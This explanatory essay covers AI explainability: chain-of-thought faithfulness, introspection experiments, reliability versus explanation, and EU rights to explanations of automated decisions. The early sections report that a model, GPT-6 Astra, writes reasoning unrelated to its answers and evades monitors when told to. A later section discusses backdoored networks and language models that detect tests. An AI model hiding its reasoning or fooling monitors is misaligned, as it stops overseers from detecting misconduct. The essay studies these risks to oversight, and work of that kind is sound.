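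A written chain of thought doesn't guarantee that readers can see how a model reached its answer. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret. A long chain may also contain steps that do nothing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a study in which altering individual steps stopped affecting the answer after 70 to 85 per cent of the chain.

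Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do this way, measured by how long it takes a person, may have grown about tenfold.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

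Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought, its actions or both. It is a weaker standard than faithfulness, since a chain of thought can omit many influences on the answer and still reveal misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. The gap remained in a test with health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

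Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so the text can't have contained the reasoning behind that answer.

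OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when the company told it to, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The first finding is easier to believe, because OpenAI has little to gain from exaggerating it.

The cause is unclear. Rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points in a study that *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites. Astra also has a looped transformer, an architecture that can run the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can take more steps without writing them out. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain why Astra has more control over its chain of thought. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about the precedent. They expect other companies to take the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps.

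### Can a model notice a planted thought?

Hint experiments check a model's text against its input, while *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) checks it against the model's activations. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". This left a pattern that represents dust. He added the pattern to the model's activations during another conversation, in which he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

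A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" could infer from its own text that a thought had been injected. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. With nothing injected, it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials, and the other publicly released models in the study also reported none.

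Injecting the same patterns didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, which is evidence against the idea that injection just makes the model more likely to say yes. Several models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts when none had been injected, and models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance overall.

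We can calculate how much a report tells us. Suppose half of all trials include an injection, the model correctly reports 20 per cent of them, and it never raises a false alarm. A correct report is then decisive. Without one, the probability that there was an injection is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

This is barely below the original 0.5, so we learn very little when the model reports nothing. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

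Another experiment comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, the model answered that it was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. The second answer was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

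These experiments show that a report can depend on the internal state it describes, but not that a model can describe the steps behind an ordinary answer. Lindsey calls models' ability to report their internal states highly unreliable and warns that they may invent the details they add, such as how the thought felt. He tested only Anthropic's models, in an artificial situation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, but tells the model that half of the trials are controls and scores noticing a thought separately from naming it.

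### Checking a self-report

Suppose a teacher asks a model to mark an essay, and it gives a low mark, citing a lack of evidence. She can test this explanation by editing the essay and having the model mark it again. The mark should rise if she adds evidence and stay the same if she changes only the student's name. If both results hold over several runs, she has good reason to accept the explanation for this essay, whether or not the model arrived at it by introspection.

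If she can see and edit the chain of thought, she can also change the sentence about evidence and let the model continue. If the mark never changes, the sentence probably didn't affect it. A researcher with the weights can also change the activations, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "spider" for "ant".

A chain of thought is stronger evidence when it mentions an influence than when it mentions none. If it credits the professor's remark and the answer changes when the remark is removed, the two pieces of evidence support each other. But even the best model in Young's study failed to credit the hint in about a tenth of the answers that switched, so a chain of thought that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened. It is weaker still for a model like Astra, which can write about a desk while it answers a question about something else. OpenAI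 is therefore looking into monitoring activations as well as text.

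## When is a reliable record enough, and when is an explanation owed?

People often rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that doctors shouldn't demand explanations of AI systems that they don't demand of drugs. He argued that both should be judged by whether there is good evidence that they work for the patients in question.

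*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues more generally that researchers can justifiably believe an AI system's results if its algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder, 2026). We trust a thermometer for the same reason, even if we don't know how it works.

Winter and colleagues' certification scheme also relies on performance, though only for low-risk uses. A model must exceed a minimum standard by a statistically significant margin, but its training doesn't have to be rerun exactly. Winter and colleagues are wary of requiring justifications for a model's decisions, because people often give simple reasons that didn't cause their own decisions, and a model's justifications might have the same flaw.

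### Using a network to find a theorem

An opaque model can be useful even if nobody trusts its answers. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing, so a connection seemed likely.

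The mathematicians then used gradients to find the three measurements that mattered most to the predictions. They based a conjecture on these, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't use the network, so if the network's results had been misleading, they would have wasted some time but wouldn't have accepted a false theorem.

Duede calls this using a network for discovery rather than justification. When the network's output is the scientific claim, or the basis for a medical diagnosis, he thinks people usually need to know how the network reached it. He thinks good results on test data provide some support, but less than most sciences require. He adds in a footnote that nobody has yet established a basis besides test results for calling a network's outputs reliable without appealing to its internal logic. Durán and Jongsma would disagree, and the answer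 depends largely on how strong the evidence of reliability can be.

### Asteroids and black holes

Doboszewski and Elder try to say what that evidence should include. One example is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope pictures. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 trails, and researchers used the volunteers' classifications to train a network. The network then found 2,487 possible new trails, of which the researchers confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how it recognised a trail, because people could look at the pictures. But about a third of its finds remained unconfirmed, so the network was useful mainly because people checked its results.

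Doboszewski and Elder propose two conditions for trusting any such method. The training data must cover a wide range of realistic possibilities, and researchers must track the biases their choices introduce. In a familiar area, they should also test the method against known results. In a new area, where there are no such results, its answers should agree with those of independent methods.

A network's reliability can depend on the range of its training data. One network trained on simulated universes could use a single galaxy to estimate, to within about 10 per cent, how much matter the galaxy's universe contained. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and researchers couldn't easily tell why. The network would have looked reliable if they had tested it only on galaxies from the first set.

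The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that takes pictures of black holes, is a harder case. Algorithms must fill gaps in its data, and the analysis takes years. The first picture, released in 2019, used data from 2017, and one released in 2025 used data from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder think opaque methods could safely speed up the monitoring of black holes the telescope has already observed, because astronomers can compare the results with those of older methods.

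They are more sceptical of a method called PRIMO, which doesn't use a neural network but produces a picture about twice as sharp. It learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how fine details relate to coarser ones. No independent method can check details too small for the telescope to resolve, so they don't consider conclusions based on those details reliable.

The simulations may also be wrong. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, none of the models the telescope's team tested matched all 11 observational constraints. The team can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the physics, a measurement or the numerical method. Doboszewski and Elder find this more worrying than the opacity of machine learning.

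### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A similar problem can arise even with a model that everyone understands. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Each coin stands for a household and moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated, even though every household would accept being in a minority.

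Anyone can understand these rules, but the rules don't explain why a real city is segregated. For that, we need evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move. Without it, the simulation shows only that segregation could happen this way. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what we can learn from a model far more than opacity does. On this view, an opaque network that predicts disease could help us understand the disease if other research supported the connections it had found.

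Her argument is convincing in the case of scientists, who want to understand something outside the model. But someone whose loan application a model has rejected wants to understand the model's decision, which evidence about borrowers in general doesn't explain.

### Rudin's objection

In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than try to explain opaque ones. People often explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that gives similar answers. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise her argument, the simpler model shows only how the original might work.

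One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that imitated its scores and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Rudin objected that the imitation might depend on race even if COMPAS didn't. COMPAS's documentation suggests that it isn't especially complicated, so the main obstacle to understanding it was that its owner kept it secret.

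Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can understand from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points system. She argues that, with extra work, developers can usually make one about as accurate as an opaque model. If that is true for a particular task, it is hard to see why a court or a bank should use the opaque one.

The best reply is that interpretable models don't perform as well as opaque ones on every task. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider expect to lose some performance if they insist on interpretable methods, although astronomers looking for star clusters found that interpretable models did about as well as existing methods. If an opaque model detected 950 of 1,000 cancers and an interpretable one detected 930, insisting on the interpretable model would mean missing 20 more cancers. London's argument seems strongest in cases like this. It is weaker for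 a loan decision based on a dozen numbers, where a points system may do just as well.

### Failures that testing misses

A good test record can also hide rare failures. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times over a million uses. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the test cases would have to resemble those that arise in use.

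Testing is even less informative if a model behaves differently when tested. Ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A network with a backdoor could pass every test that didn't contain its trigger, and a language model might detect a test from the wording of the prompt. More tests of the same kind would only confirm how the model behaves in tests.

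Defenders of reliability can reply that testers should disguise their tests and monitor the model in real use, as regulators monitor drugs after approval. They can also point out that current explanations don't solve the problem. Lindsey and colleagues warned that when circuit tracing finds nothing wrong, this is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Critics can answer that looking inside a model has sometimes produced leads that tests alone wouldn't have. For example, Anthropic's autoencoders suggested that a model was thinking about how its work would be graded.

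For a simple enough task, an interpretable model avoids much of this problem because people can read the rule it will apply to cases nobody has tested. For a large language model, neither a clean test record nor a clean inspection rules out a rare or hidden failure, so the safest response is to limit the harm such a failure could do, for example by having a person approve important actions.

### A refused phone contract

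Even a model with an excellent record can be wrong about one person, and European law gives people some rights to find out why. The main judgment on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman the Court calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

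CK asked how the company had reached this result. It told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and it gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law by not explaining enough, but the city of Vienna wouldn't enforce the ruling. When CK challenged this, another court appointed an expert, who thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores for comparison.

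The European Court had to decide what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. People have a right to contest such decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for them.

The Court therefore ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

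This is close to the distinction between having a network's numbers and understanding its decision. Publishing billions of weights wouldn't satisfy the Court, but the Court doesn't seem to require a complete account of a network's internal mechanism. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the system reached its result.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. That court doesn't decide the underlying dispute, so the court in Vienna had to apply the ruling to CK.

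### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, adds another right to an explanation. The table compares this right with the one CK used.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions it covers | fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
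| Who must explain | the organisation responsible for processing the personal data | the organisation using the AI system |
| What it must explain | the procedure and principles it actually applied to the data | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. SAIG's guide to the Act's deadlines includes credit scoring and recruitment among the Annex III uses. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the article could help someone whose application a bank employee rejected after looking at a model's score. But other laws can create exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc therefore argues that the article's practical effect may be limited.

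It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments to the Act came into force six days earlier. They postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

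Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's updated text marks no changes to it, so the date it starts to apply appears to be the same. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that, until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system whose decisions it must explain.

### One loan refusal

Suppose Elena applies for a loan, and a bank's network gives her a score of 58 when she needs 60. The bank says that 95 per cent of the people it lends to repay their loans. That is a good record, but it covers only people the bank accepted. The bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record can't show how often its refusals are mistaken. Researchers don't have this problem with the asteroid trails a network finds, because they can check them by looking at the pictures.

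Elena could ask for four other things.

| What she could get | What it would tell her | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A log | which data and which version of the model the bank used | why those data led to a refusal |
| An exact rerun | whether that model gives 58 for those data | whether the data are correct |
| A statement of what would have changed the decision | what she could correct, contest or do differently | why the network works this way |
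| An account of the internal mechanism | which steps inside the network produced the score | whether it is fair to judge people this way |

The log lists her debts as €9,000, but she has already repaid €6,000. She may not need further explanation, because she can ask the bank to correct the figure. The Court treated the right to check personal data as separate from the right to an explanation.

An auditor reruns the model on the logged data and also gets 58. This supports the bank's account of what it ran, but the rerun repeats the mistake about Elena's debts. When the auditor corrects the debts to €3,000, the score rises to 63 and she qualifies.

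Now suppose she really does owe €9,000. The bank tries other amounts and finds that she would qualify with debts of €6,000 or less, if nothing else changed. The Court thought this kind of statement could be enough, and the bank can provide it without knowing what any neuron does. The bank should also tell her about other changes that would have worked, such as a higher income, because paying off debts may not be her easiest option. And it should say how long the statement will remain valid, because if the bank retrains its network next month, she could pay off €3,000 and still be refused.

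Elena probably doesn't need to know the internal mechanism, but a regulator might. Suppose people from her district get lower scores than people elsewhere with the same finances. The regulator can confirm that the address affects the score by changing it and nothing else. But the network might be using the address to estimate how often people move, or to infer their ethnic origin. An inspector with the weights could look for features that respond to ethnic origin, suppress them and see whether the scores change. If they do, the bank will know that removing the address may not be enough, because the network could get the same information from applicants' names. The regulator can object to the lower scores without this result, but the bank may need it to fix them.
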